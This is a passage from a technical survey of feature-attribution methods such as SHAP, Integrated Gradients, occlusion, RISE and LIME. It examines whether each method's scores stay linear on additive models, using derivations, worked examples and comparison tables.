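The reply works for prediction but causes trouble when someone acts on the scores. *Shapley Sets* (2023) points out that conditional scores can lead people to change features that have no effect on the outcome. If a credit model uses income and ignores a correlated feature such as the number of bank accounts, an applicant might open another account and get the same decision.

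Conditional values are also difficult to compute because each set of kept features needs its own conditional distribution, and twenty features have more than a million such sets. Marginal SHAP on an additive model needs only one average per feature. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as the standard one but notes that these distributions are typically unknown. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), earlier methods offered no confidence intervals with established guarantees for conditional importances over a whole population. The paper tries to provide them.

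However, estimates of conditional values are not necessarily less stable. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) repeated both calculations five times with different random seeds for two models trained on a diabetes dataset. The three highest-ranked features were the same in 83.9% of comparisons between runs with conditional replacement and 77.0% with marginal replacement. The conditional estimator used 313 training observations and 1,000 random samples, while the marginal one used 100 reference inputs and 256 sets of features. The difference may partly reflect these settings, and scores that are stable across runs can still be wrong.

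### Inputs that never occur

The most common objection to marginal replacement is that it creates impossible inputs. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data in which the method may keep the marital status "never married" and draw the family relationship "husband". No such person appears in the training data, so the model's output for that input may be arbitrary.

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) explains how this can mislead. Two models that agree on all realistic inputs can have very different marginal scores, because the scores also depend on the models' outputs on unrealistic inputs. A dishonest developer can exploit this. The paper describes earlier experiments with models that based their predictions entirely on sensitive features, such as racial background. Researchers made those features' scores disappear by changing the models'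 outputs only on unrealistic inputs.

The objection is much weaker for an additive model. The score $f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$ uses only the sub-model's outputs at individual values that occur in the data. For example, "never married" and "husband" each have their own term, and both values occur in the data, though never together. A developer who wants to change the output for an impossible combination has to change one of these terms, which normally changes realistic predictions too.

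It does not disappear entirely, because features can be so closely related that changes to two sub-models cancel on every realistic input, as with the two thermometers. Suppose $x_1$ is a sensitive attribute and $x_2$, perhaps a postcode indicator, always equals $x_1$. The models $f(x) = x_1$ and $g(x) = x_2$ then make the same prediction for every real person. Marginal SHAP gives the sensitive attribute all the credit in the first model and none in the second, whereas conditional SHAP gives each feature half in both.

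Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, count such hidden dependence on sensitive attributes among the main drawbacks of marginal replacement. An auditor who wants to know whether decisions track a protected attribute will probably agree. But conditional SHAP can't show which of the two columns the model uses, which a developer needs to know to fix the model. The auditor and developer could also directly measure the correlation between the model's predictions and the attribute.

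People who read explanations may care less about realism than researchers do. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that analysts rated one variant of SHAP as the clearest, even though it draws every absent feature separately and so creates even more impossible combinations. On an additive model, this variant gives the same scores as marginal SHAP because the scores depend only on the features' marginal distributions. The finding suggests that a rule based on the model alone is easier to follow, though that doesn't make its explanations correct.

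### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues argue that neither version is right in general. They call marginal replacement "true to the model" and conditional replacement "true to the data", and they support their argument with two experiments.

In the first, a logistic regression predicts whether borrowers on a lending platform will default. For each applicant, Chen and colleagues rank the features by their SHAP scores and set up to ten of them to their average values, one at a time in that order. The predicted log-odds of default fall much faster when the ranking comes from marginal SHAP. This result is guaranteed because the log-odds of a logistic regression are additive. Setting feature $j$ to its mean $\mu_j$ lowers them by $\beta_j(x_j - \mu_j)$, which is exactly the marginal SHAP score, so no other ranking could lower them faster.

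*Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) criticises the experiment on different grounds. It argues that explanations that are true to the model separate it from the setting in which people use it, which makes its effect on real populations harder to judge. The paper regards the preference for such explanations as a value judgement. That seems fair, though an applicant who wants to know why a particular bank refused a loan has good reason to share that preference.

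In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues take real gene-activity data from leukaemia patients and simulate a drug response as the sum of 40 out of 1,000 genes plus noise. They then fit a lasso, a linear regression that tends to select a few features from each correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional SHAP recovers more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal SHAP, because conditional SHAP also gives credit to genes that the lasso left out. A biologist choosing genes for further tests would therefore prefer conditional SHAP.

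Marginal SHAP can provide a similar benefit when the model is an elastic net, a linear regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated features. It recovers more true genes from an elastic net than from a lasso, and Chen and colleagues found this approach about as effective as conditional SHAP. Estimating the quantities needed for conditional SHAP took six hours on a laptop, while tuning and fitting the elastic net took seconds. If we want to learn about the data, it may be better to fit a model that represents the correlations and then explain that model faithfully.

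Chen and colleagues hope to avoid the choice by rewriting a model in terms of independent underlying factors, but the rewritten model may not be additive. If $x_2 = 0.8z_1 + 0.6z_2$ with independent factors $z_1$ and $z_2$, the sub-model $x_2^2$ becomes $0.64z_1^2 + 0.36z_2^2 + 0.96z_1z_2$, which contains an interaction. The scores would also describe the factors instead of the original features.

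Sarpong and Commey (2026) also take a practical view, arguing that marginal values suit debugging and conditional values suit questions about predictive importance, so authors should state which they computed.

### What the definition takes for granted

Linearity for additive models favors one side of this dispute. The definition does not let a feature's relation to the other features affect its score, so it assumes that a contribution is a property of the function, not of the data. On this view, a feature with no term in the function contributes nothing, however much it reveals about the others.

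Advocates of conditional replacement reject this assumption, so they need not be troubled that conditional SHAP is not linear. Raising this as an objection only restates the disagreement in mathematical form. To argue against conditional SHAP, a critic has to show that the question at hand is about the function, as Janzing and colleagues try to do.

Conditional SHAP satisfies the narrower definition of Gajewski and colleagues, which covers only independent perturbations. Under the definition of Bilodeau and colleagues, only marginal SHAP qualifies, so their impossibility theorem covers only marginal SHAP. They leave conditional SHAP to future work and expect similar results with a different kind of proof.

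## Which methods have the property

Marginal SHAP is linear for additive models because it subtracts the model's outputs at pairs of inputs that differ in only one feature, which cancels the sub-models for all other features. Differentiating with respect to $x_j$ also removes them, since every sub-model except $f_j$ is constant in $x_j$. Most methods that use one of these two operations have the property. RISE uses neither, and whether LIME has the property depends on its settings.

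Several methods give the same score on an additive model, abbreviated here as

$$s_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)] .$$

This is marginal SHAP's score, and any method that is both complete and linear must give it.

### Gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients

For an additive model, the gradient gives feature $j$ the score

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x) = f_j'(x_j),$$

which is also the slope of $f_j$ as a model on its own. The gradient is therefore linear for additive models. In the running example, $f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2^2$ at $(1, 0)$, the scores are 2 and 0. Multiplying each slope by $x_j$, as some methods do, keeps the property because the factor involves only feature $j$.

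SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the input with random noise $\varepsilon$ added:

$$\Phi(f, \mu, x)_j = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x + \varepsilon)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f_j'(x_j + \varepsilon_j)\big].$$

Only the noise in feature $j$ remains on the right-hand side, so the noise in different features need not be independent. For the sub-model $x_j^3$ and noise with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, the score is $3x_j^2 + 3\sigma^2$, which is higher than it would be without noise but still doesn't depend on the other features.

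Even averaging the *squared* slopes would keep the property under dependent noise, because differentiating removes the other sub-models before the squaring. VARSHAP instead squares deviations of the whole output, which includes all the sub-models.

Integrated Gradients also starts from slopes, but its scores add up to a difference in output. For a general baseline distribution, Bilodeau and colleagues write it as

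$$\Phi(f, \mu, x)_j = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\Big[(x_j - X_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(X + \alpha(x - X)\big)\,d\alpha\Big].$$

Each draw $X$ serves as the reference point for one straight line to $x$. If $f$ is additive, the slope at each point is $f_j'(X_j + \alpha(x_j - X_j))$. Substituting $u = X_j + \alpha(x_j - X_j)$, with $du = (x_j - X_j)\,d\alpha$, gives

$$(x_j - X_j)\int_0^1 f_j'\big(X_j + \alpha(x_j - X_j)\big)\,d\alpha = \int_{X_j}^{x_j} f_j'(u)\,du = f_j(x_j) - f_j(X_j).$$

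The average over the draws is $s_j$, which depends on $\mu$ only through the marginal $\mu_j$. Integrated Gradients is therefore linear under any baseline distribution, including one with correlated features.

The last equality holds if we can recover $f_j$ by integrating its slope. We can do this when $f_j$ has kinks, as in neural networks with ReLU units, but not when it has jumps. Suppose $f_j$ is 0 below 0.5 and 1 above, as in a decision tree with one split. Its slope is 0 everywhere except at the jump, so Integrated Gradients gives a score of 0 even when the output rises from 0 at the reference point to 1 at the input. The score is 0 both in the full model and for $f_j$ alone, so linearity still holds, but completeness fails.

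Software replaces the integral with an average over a finite number of points, with similar consequences. In the running example, ten equally spaced points at $\alpha = 0.1, 0.2, \dots, 1$ give scores of 2 and −0.9 instead of 2 and −1. The error in feature 2's score does not depend on feature 1, but the scores add up to 1.1 instead of 1, the amount by which the output at $x$ exceeds the average output.

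### Occlusion and related methods

Sarpong and Commey group occlusion, RISE and LIME together, because all three depend on a choice of perturbation distribution. Occlusion is the simplest of them. It replaces one feature, leaves the others at their actual values and records how much the output falls:

$$\Phi(f, \mu, x)_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_{-j}, X_j)\big] = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)] = s_j,$$

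where $x_{-j}$ denotes the actual values of the other features and $X_j$ comes from the marginal $\mu_j$. The method is linear, and on additive models its scores have the right total. With interactions they need not. For the product $x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$ with reference point $(0, 0)$, removing either feature lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each scores 1 and the total is 2.

Occlusion can lose the property when it is applied to patches of an image. A single pixel rarely matters, so analysts tend to grey out a square patch. For an additive model, the output then falls by the sum of $s_l$ over all pixels $l$ in the patch, where $s_l$ is the drop from greying out pixel $l$ alone. If the software assigns this whole drop to the centre pixel, that pixel's attribution includes its neighbours' contributions, even if the pixels are independent. The property holds if we treat each patch as a single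 feature and the patches do not overlap.

The other variant of occlusion replaces feature $j$ with a value drawn from its distribution given the other features. Take $f(x) = x_1$ at $(1, 1)$, with standard normal features and a correlation of 0.8. The replacement for feature 1 averages 0.8, so feature 1 scores 0.2 instead of 1. Feature 2, which the model doesn't use, scores 0. In this example, conditional SHAP gives some of the credit to feature 2, whereas this form of occlusion gives most of the credit to neither feature.

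We can also start with every feature absent and fix only feature $j$. The average output then rises by the partial dependence on feature $j$ minus its average, which is again $s_j$. Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, point out that without the subtraction, the sum of the $p$ curves has an average about $p$ times too large. They also note that partial dependence recovers the components of an additive function, but the version with conditional averages does so only if all features are independent.

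Break Down fixes the features one after another in a chosen order and gives each one the resulting change in the average output. On an additive model with marginal replacement, that change is $s_j$ in every order. Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, show that the order can matter when the model is not additive, using a random forest that predicts survival on the Titanic. For a two-year-old boy in second class, fixing ticket class before age lowers the average predicted chance of survival by 6.6 percentage points, while fixing it after age raises that chance by 48 points.

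Gosiewska and Biecek write that LIME, SHAP and Break Down would give similar results on an additive model. This is right for Break Down and marginal SHAP, which agree exactly. LIME often reports slopes, which are on a different scale, and with some settings its scores aren't linear.

### RISE

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced RISE in 2018 to explain image classifiers. The method covers the image with thousands of random masks and gives each pixel the model's average output over the masks that keep that pixel. Let $M_j$ be 1 if a mask keeps feature $j$ and 0 if it replaces the feature with a reference value. For an additive model the score is

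$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid M_j = 1] = f_j(x_j) + \sum_{l \neq j}\Big(\mathbb{E}[f_l(X_l)] + P(M_l = 1 \mid M_j = 1)\,s_l\Big).$$

The sum contains the average outputs of all the other sub-models, so RISE isn't linear. If a fair coin decides separately whether to keep each feature in the running example, the scores are

$$2 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = 2.5 \quad \text{and} \quad 0 + \tfrac12 \cdot 2 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0 = 1 .$$

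Alone, the two sub-models would score 2 and 0.

For a heat map this leakage can be harmless. If the masks keep each feature independently with probability $q$, the formula becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid M_j = 1] = C + (1 - q)\,s_j, \qquad C = \sum_{l=1}^{p}\big(\mathbb{E}[f_l(X_l)] + q\,s_l\big).$$

The constant $C$ is the same for every feature, so RISE ranks the features of an additive model in the same order as marginal SHAP. But $C$ differs between images, so a pixel's scores in two images are not comparable.

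An obvious repair is to subtract the average output over the masks that drop feature $j$:

$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid M_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid M_j = 0] = s_j + \sum_{l \neq j}\big[P(M_l = 1 \mid M_j = 1) - P(M_l = 1 \mid M_j = 0)\big]\,s_l .$$

The square bracket is zero if the mask entries for $j$ and $l$ are independent, so the difference is linear for additive models when all entries are independent. If the entries are independent fair coin tosses, the difference is the Banzhaf value, because every set of other features is equally likely.

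To make a mask, RISE draws a coarse grid of independent on-or-off cells, enlarges it to the size of the image with smooth transitions and shifts it by a random amount. Neighbouring pixels therefore tend to be kept or removed together. Suppose the mask entries of two neighbours agree 80% of the time, each is kept half of the time, and the model is $f(x) = x_1$ at $(1, 1)$ with a black reference of 0. The average output is 0.8 when the second pixel is kept and 0.2 when it is removed, so that pixel's difference is 0.6 although the model does not use it. The subtraction removes the constant that all pixels share, but a pixel still gets credit for its neighbours' effects.

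Coarse masks are useful because hiding isolated pixels removes little of the information most classifiers use in an image. However, they make RISE better at locating regions than pixels.

### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) samples inputs around $x$, fits a linear regression to the model's outputs and uses the coefficients as scores. It usually gives more weight to samples close to $x$. Whether LIME has the property depends on the details of this procedure, which vary between applications.

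**Binary masks.** For images and text, the regression uses variables $z_j$ that are 1 if feature $j$ is present and 0 if a reference value $x'_j$ replaces it. The output of an additive model is then

$$\sum_{l=1}^{p} f_l(x'_l) + \sum_{l=1}^{p} z_l\,\big[f_l(x_l) - f_l(x'_l)\big].$$

An additive model's output on masked inputs is a linear function of the mask variables $z_l$, so least squares with an intercept fits it without error. The coefficient of $z_j$ is $f_j(x_j) - f_j(x'_j)$, whatever the weights and even if the masks tend to drop certain features together, as long as the masks vary enough to separate the features' effects. KernelSHAP is a regression of this kind, with weights that make the coefficients equal to Shapley values on models with interactions too.

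The intercept is needed unless the output is zero when every feature is absent. *InstaSHAP* (2025) writes LIME as least squares over masks with no intercept, so any constant in the masked output has to go into the scores. For example, suppose $f(x) = x_1 + 3$ is explained at $(1, 1)$ with reference point $(0, 0)$, and each mask keeps each feature independently with probability $1/2$. Without an intercept, the scores are 3 and 2, although the model does not use feature 2. Subtracting the output at the reference point first gives the correct scores of 1 and 0.

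**Bins.** For tables of numbers, the default version of LIME divides each feature's range into bins, such as quartiles, and sets $z_j = 1$ if a sampled value falls into the same bin $B_j$ as $x_j$. If the method draws the features independently, least squares with an intercept gives

$$\mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j) \mid X_j \in B_j] - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j) \mid X_j \notin B_j].$$

LIME's usual distance weights are products of one factor per feature, so the features remain independent after weighting. Because the formula contains only feature $j$, this version is linear for additive models.

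For a linear sub-model $\beta_j x_j$, the score is $\beta_j$ times the difference between the average value inside the bin and the average outside it. This agrees with *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), which proves that on linear functions the scores are proportional to the coefficients and unused features score 0. The factor of proportionality can be zero, however. With three equally likely bins and a symmetric distribution, the average inside the middle bin equals the average outside it, so a value in that bin scores 0 however large its coefficient is. An earlier analysis, *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), warned that poor parameter choices can make LIME miss important features.

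Binning also works badly for models with jumps, and Garreau and von Luxburg report misleading artefacts for models that partition the input space, such as trees. For example, suppose $x_j$ is standard normal and split into quartile bins, and $f_j$ is 1 when $x_j > 1$ and 0 otherwise. An input with $x_j = 0.8$ lies in the top quartile, which starts at 0.67. For this input $f_j$ is 0, but 63% of the values in the bin exceed 1, so LIME gives a score of 0.63. Marginal SHAP gives −0.16, because the output is below average.

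**Gaussian perturbations.** LIME can also use the feature values themselves in the regression. Suppose it draws them from a Gaussian centred on $x$, gives all samples equal weight and fits an intercept without a penalty. With unlimited samples, the coefficients $\beta_j$ then solve

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(X_k, f(X)\big) = \sum_{j=1}^{p} \mathrm{Cov}(X_k, X_j)\,\beta_j \qquad \text{for every } k .$$

A standard result called Stein's lemma allows us to calculate the left side. For jointly Gaussian features,

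$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(X_k, f_j(X_j)\big) = \mathrm{Cov}(X_k, X_j)\,\mathbb{E}[f_j'(X_j)].$$

Adding this up over all sub-models gives the right side of the first equation with $\beta_j = \mathbb{E}[f_j'(X_j)]$. These coefficients are the only solution unless some feature is an exact linear combination of others. LIME therefore gives the same score as SmoothGrad with the same noise. LIME is linear for additive models even when the perturbations are correlated, because the regression separates the features' effects.

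This can fail when the features are not jointly normal. If $X_1$ is standard normal and $X_2 = X_1^2 - 1$, as in the earlier example of dependence without correlation, then the model $f(x) = x_1^2$ always equals $X_2 + 1$. The regression therefore gives feature 2, which the model does not use, a score of 1 and gives feature 1 a score of 0.

When the perturbations are correlated, weighting them by distance can again make a feature's score depend slightly on the other features. Gaussian weights narrow each feature's effective distribution by an amount that depends on its correlations with the others. With two features, unit variances, a correlation of 0.5 and weights $e^{-\lVert X - x \rVert^2/2}$, the effective variance of each feature is 0.467, compared with 0.5 for a single feature. The sub-model $x_1^3$ at $x_1 = 0$ therefore scores 1.4 in the two-feature model and 1.5 alone.

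**Ridge penalty.** Many implementations add $\lambda \sum_j \beta_j^2$ to the squared error to keep the coefficients small. If the features are independent, this multiplies the score of feature $j$ by $\sigma_j^2/(\sigma_j^2 + \lambda)$, where $\sigma_j^2$ is its perturbation variance. The scores shrink, but the method stays linear because each factor depends only on its own feature. Under correlation, the regression can reduce the penalty by spreading a coefficient over several features. For $f(x) = x_1$ with unit variances, a correlation of 0.5 and $\lambda = 1$, the coefficients are

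$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 2 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.467 \\ 0.133 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Linearity would require 0.5 and 0, the scores of $x_1$ and of the zero function on their own.

This example applies the penalty to the *average* squared error. If the software instead adds the same penalty to the *sum* over 1,000 equally weighted samples, the penalty is a thousand times weaker relative to the error, and feature 2's score falls to about 0.0007. So in practice the leak may be too small to notice.

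**A penalty without an intercept.** Here the scores leak even with independent perturbations. Take $f(x) = x_1$ at $(1, 1)$, a perturbation variance of 0.1 and $\lambda = 1$. Without an intercept, the regression depends on average products of the raw values instead of covariances. Both features are usually close to 1, so the average of $X_1 X_2$ is 1 and the average of $X_1^2$ is 1.1. The two features look almost interchangeable to the regression:

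$$\begin{pmatrix} 2.1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2.1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 1.1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.384 \\ 0.293 \end{pmatrix}.$$

On its own, $x_1$ would score $1.1/2.1 = 0.524$. Subtracting $x$ from every sample and fitting an intercept removes this leak.

LIME users often limit an explanation to the few features with the largest coefficients. This makes the explanation easier to read but breaks linearity. For example, if an explanation may contain only one feature, feature 2 scores 0 when the model is $2x_1 + x_2$, but 1 when the model is $x_2$ alone.

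### Tests against known contributions

These derivations assume exact averages and unlimited samples. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) tested how such methods perform in practice, using models whose formulas give each term's contribution. It compared KernelSHAP, LIME, partial dependence, SHAPR (an R package that estimates conditional SHAP) and MAPLE, which fits a local linear regression to training examples that a random forest treats as similar to $x$.

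Carmichael and Scheirer generated 2,000 random formulas with 2 to 1,024 features, some of which the formula did not use. They drew the feature values independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. They took the true contribution of a term, such as $e^{x_4}$, to be its value at the input. If a term contained several features, they compared its value with the sum of those features' scores.

They measured error mainly by the Euclidean distance between the true and estimated contributions, which reflects errors in size, and the cosine distance, which reflects errors in direction. A perfect explanation has a cosine distance of 0. Carmichael and Scheirer (2021) explain in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, an earlier version of the study, that a cosine distance of 1 means the two lists of contributions are orthogonal and 2 means they point in opposite directions.

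SHAP came closest to the true contributions on these formulas, and every method got worse with more features and more interactions. Carmichael and Scheirer show the results for purely additive formulas in plots but do not give exact errors for them. They do give figures for generalized additive models and neural networks trained on real data, though these can include interactions. The average cosine distances were:

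| Data and model | Partial dependence | LIME | MAPLE | SHAP | SHAPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices, additive model | 0.340 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
| Boston house prices, neural network | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
| COMPAS reoffending data, additive model | 0.821 | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.000 | – |
| COMPAS reoffending data, neural network | 0.328 | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.001 | – |
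| FICO credit data, additive model | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.003 | – |
| FICO credit data, neural network | 0.761 | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.001 | – |
| Handwritten digits, neural network | 0.660 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.049 | 0.175 |

SHAP's tiny errors on the first six models match the theory. Exact marginal SHAP would give the correct total even for a group of interacting features, if no other term uses them. This follows from linearity in the model, the dummy property and completeness. SHAP's larger errors on complicated formulas therefore probably come from estimation. KernelSHAP samples only some sets of features, and the experiment condensed the reference data into 100 cluster centres.

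SHAPR did worse than SHAP, which surprised Carmichael and Scheirer because SHAPR takes correlations into account. On real data, a worse score is expected because conditional replacement moves credit between correlated features, and the test counts every such move as an error. The features in the synthetic formulas were independent, so the two methods should have agreed. SHAPR's poor results there point to errors in its estimates.

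The poor results for partial dependence and LIME should be interpreted more cautiously. Carmichael and Scheirer adjusted SHAP's scores for the average it subtracts, but they describe no similar adjustment for partial dependence, whose raw curves include the other features' averages. They also observe that some estimated curves had the right shape but the wrong level. Centring the curves and applying the same adjustment as for SHAP might have removed much of this error.

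One test of LIME multiplies each coefficient by the feature's value and compares the product with the feature's true contribution. The two match if the sub-model is a straight line through the origin, but not if it is curved. For the parabola $x_2^2$ at $x_2 = 3$, Gaussian LIME reports a slope of 6, so the test compares $6 \cdot 3 = 18$ with the true value of 9. The slope still doesn't depend on the other features, so a method can be linear for additive models and fail this test. To test linearity directly, one could run a method on the full model and then on each sub-model alone, and compare the scores.

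Some methods often failed to produce any explanation. LIME produced explanations for only 39% of the synthetic formulas, compared with 91% for SHAP. Its perturbations often fell outside the range where a formula was defined, as with the logarithm of a negative number. LIME seemed to improve as the number of features grew only because it succeeded on the simpler formulas. SHAPR produced explanations for 40% of the formulas and failed on the rest mostly because it ran out of memory or time.

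Individual explanations could also mislead. One feature in the Boston data is based on the share of Black residents in a town. Carmichael and Scheirer measured how far each method's curve for this feature was from the neural network's true curve, relative to the spread of the true contributions. The error was 0.13 for SHAP, 1.68 for SHAPR, 3.04 for LIME and 3.59 for MAPLE. MAPLE missed the feature's effect altogether, so someone using it to check the model for racial bias could have wrongly concluded that there was none.

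The experiment used the software of its time, mostly with default settings, so its ranking is weak evidence of how a carefully configured LIME would perform today. The 2021 version also includes the caveat that such a test can expose a bad method but can't prove that a method is faithful for all models.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, test how well one can rebuild a model's predictions from its explanations. They turn each explanation into one curve per feature, add up the curves and compare the total with the model's output on unseen data. For SHAP and LIME, they sort the scores by feature value into 20 bins and average the scores within each bin.

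If the features are independent, the sum of the centred partial dependence curves is provably the best additive approximation to any model. If the model is additive, the sum is exact even when features are correlated. In tests on 13 real datasets and 9 synthetic designs, SHAP did slightly worse than partial dependence when the features were independent, but did best on real data with dependent features. These tests used trained models such as random forests and neural networks, which are seldom exactly additive.

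This test can't replace a comparison with known contributions. If two features always move together, credit can shift from one to the other without changing the total or making the predictions worse. Carmichael and Scheirer likewise found that scores can add up to accurate predictions even when the individual contributions are wrong.

Selbæk and Hammer also deliberately damaged explanations to test whether common quality measures would detect the damage. Measures that favour simple explanations gave better scores to the damaged ones. This matters for VARSHAP because Gajewski and colleagues compare it with KernelSHAP and LIME using measures of faithfulness, robustness and complexity. They justify this choice by the lack of a known right answer. Additive models do have one, at least for the score a feature should get relative to its sub-model, so a comparison on such models would be a useful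 addition.

### The methods compared

The table lists each method's score for feature $j$ on an additive model. "Complete" refers to all models, including those with interactions. The last column shows whether linearity requires independence between the perturbed features or, for RISE, between the mask entries. The entries for SHAP and VARSHAP use the results derived earlier, with the positive sign for VARSHAP's score.

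| Method | Score on an additive model | Linear | Complete | Independence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $f_j'(x_j)$ | yes | no | no |
| SmoothGrad | $\mathbb{E}[f_j'(x_j + \varepsilon_j)]$ | yes | no | no |
| Integrated Gradients | $s_j$ | yes | yes, without jumps | no |
| Occlusion of one feature, marginal replacement | $s_j$ | yes | only on additive models | no |
| Centred partial dependence | $s_j$ | yes | only on additive models | no |
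| RISE | $f_j(x_j)$ plus the other sub-models' averages | no | no | does not help |
| RISE, kept minus dropped | $s_j$ if mask entries are independent | if independent | only on additive models | yes |
| LIME, binary masks, intercept, no penalty | $s_j$ | yes | only on additive models | no |
| LIME, bins, intercept, no penalty | average of $f_j$ inside the bin minus average outside | if independent | no | yes |
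| LIME, Gaussian, equal weights, intercept, no penalty | $\mathbb{E}[f_j'(X_j)]$ | yes | no | no |
| LIME, Gaussian, equal weights, intercept, ridge penalty | $\frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sigma_j^2 + \lambda}\,\mathbb{E}[f_j'(X_j)]$ if independent | if independent | no | yes |
| LIME, Gaussian, ridge penalty, no intercept | depends on all features | no | no | does not help |
| Marginal SHAP | $s_j$ | yes | yes | no |
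| Conditional SHAP | $s_j$ plus leakage | if independent | yes | yes |
| VARSHAP, marginal replacement | $\mathrm{Var}(f_j(X_j))$ if independent | if independent | no | yes, pairwise |

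## What it means to isolate a feature's contribution

Most of the methods in the table are linear for additive models, yet some give slopes, some give differences in output and one gives variances. Gajewski and colleagues write that, because of linearity, VARSHAP's scores "precisely isolate and quantify" what each feature contributes to the output's variance. Linearity does imply this isolation, but it doesn't determine which quantity a method isolates.

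### What a score cannot depend on

On an additive model, a linear method's score for feature $j$ depends only on $f_j$, $\mu_j$ and $x_j$, the arguments on the right side of the definition. This amounts to three separate claims. The score of feature $j$ does not change with

- the other sub-models,
- the other features' values, or
- the other features' distributions.

Suppose a bank uses an additive model of default risk. If it replaces the curve for debts but keeps the curve for income, nobody's score for income changes. (Refitting the whole model to new data would usually change both curves.) The income scores also stay the same if the bank switches to a reference population with larger debts but the same distribution of incomes.

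A method can satisfy one of these claims and violate the others. For example, an analyst might divide all SHAP scores by the standard deviation of the output over the reference population, to make models with different scales comparable. Each feature's score would then not depend on the other features' values, but it would depend on their sub-models and distributions. In the running example, $f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2^2$ at $(1, 0)$, feature 1 would score $2/\sqrt{6} = 0.82$. If the second term became $3x_2^2$, the score would fall to $2/\sqrt{22} = 0.43$, although nothing about feature 1 has changed.

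Together, the three claims are slightly weaker than linearity, which also requires that a feature's score not depend on the number of other features. The earlier method that multiplies every marginal SHAP score by the number of features satisfies all three claims but isn't linear.

### Which quantity a score measures

The three claims restrict what can influence a score but don't require the score to mean anything, so even a rule that always returns 7 satisfies them. The next table shows four more useful quantities for the running example, at the original input and at $(1, 3)$. The reference features are still independent and standard normal, and the local perturbations are independent Gaussians with variance 0.01, centred on the input.

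| Quantity | Scores at (1, 0) | Scores at (1, 3) | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred effect | 2 and −1 | 2 and 8 | How far does this value move the output from its average? |
| Gradient | 2 and 0 | 2 and 6 | How fast does the output change if the feature increases slightly? |
| Variance, reference distribution | 4 and 2 | 4 and 2 | How much does the feature contribute to the spread of outputs in the population? |
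| Variance, local perturbations | 0.04 and 0.0002 | 0.04 and 0.3602 | How much would small errors in this value make the output vary? |

All four quantities are isolated, so feature 1 keeps its scores when feature 2 changes from 0 to 3. But they differ in sign for feature 2 at the original input, where its centred effect is negative, its gradient is zero and both variances are positive.

The variance under the reference distribution is the same at every input, so for an additive model it gives all applicants the same scores and can't explain why one applicant's prediction differs from another's. It would help a modeller who wants to know which features drive the differences between customers' predictions in general. An engineer deciding which of a machine's sensors needs the most accurate calibration would do better with the variance under local perturbations.

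The size of the local perturbations also matters. With perturbation variance $t$, the two features score $4t$ and $2t^2$ at $(1, 0)$. Feature 1 scores twice as much as feature 2 at $t = 1$ and 200 times as much at $t = 0.01$. When $t$ is above 2, feature 2 scores higher. VARSHAP's setting for how local the explanation should be can therefore reverse the ranking, even though the scores remain isolated at every setting.

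The gradient also depends on the unit of measurement. If feature 1 is a length and we record it in centimetres instead of metres, its gradient falls from 2 to 0.02. The other three quantities don't change if we convert the reference values and the perturbations too.

### Recovering the sub-models

Since a linear method's score for feature $j$ depends only on $x_j$ once we fix the model and the distribution, we can plot it as a curve. We compute the score for many inputs and place a point for each at its value of $x_j$. For the centred effect, the points lie on

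$$f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)],$$

which is the sub-model shifted by a constant. In the running example, the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 of feature 2 give scores of −1, 0, 3 and 8, which trace the parabola lowered by 1. The plot doesn't reveal the constant, but the model itself doesn't determine it either.

The other quantities reveal less. A plot of the gradient shows the slope of $f_j$, which we can integrate to recover a smooth sub-model up to a constant. The variance under the reference distribution is constant, so its plot is a horizontal line. The variance under local perturbations shows where the sub-model is steep but not whether it rises or falls, since $x_2^2$ and $-x_2^2$ get the same scores.

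In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg prove a more general version of this recovery result. They define *n-Shapley values*, which score single features and groups of up to $n$ features. If no term in the model involves more than $n$ features, these scores recover the terms of a decomposition of the model. For $n = 1$, they are ordinary Shapley values, and the result covers additive models. The result holds for marginal replacement however the features depend on each other, but for conditional replacement only if the features are independent.

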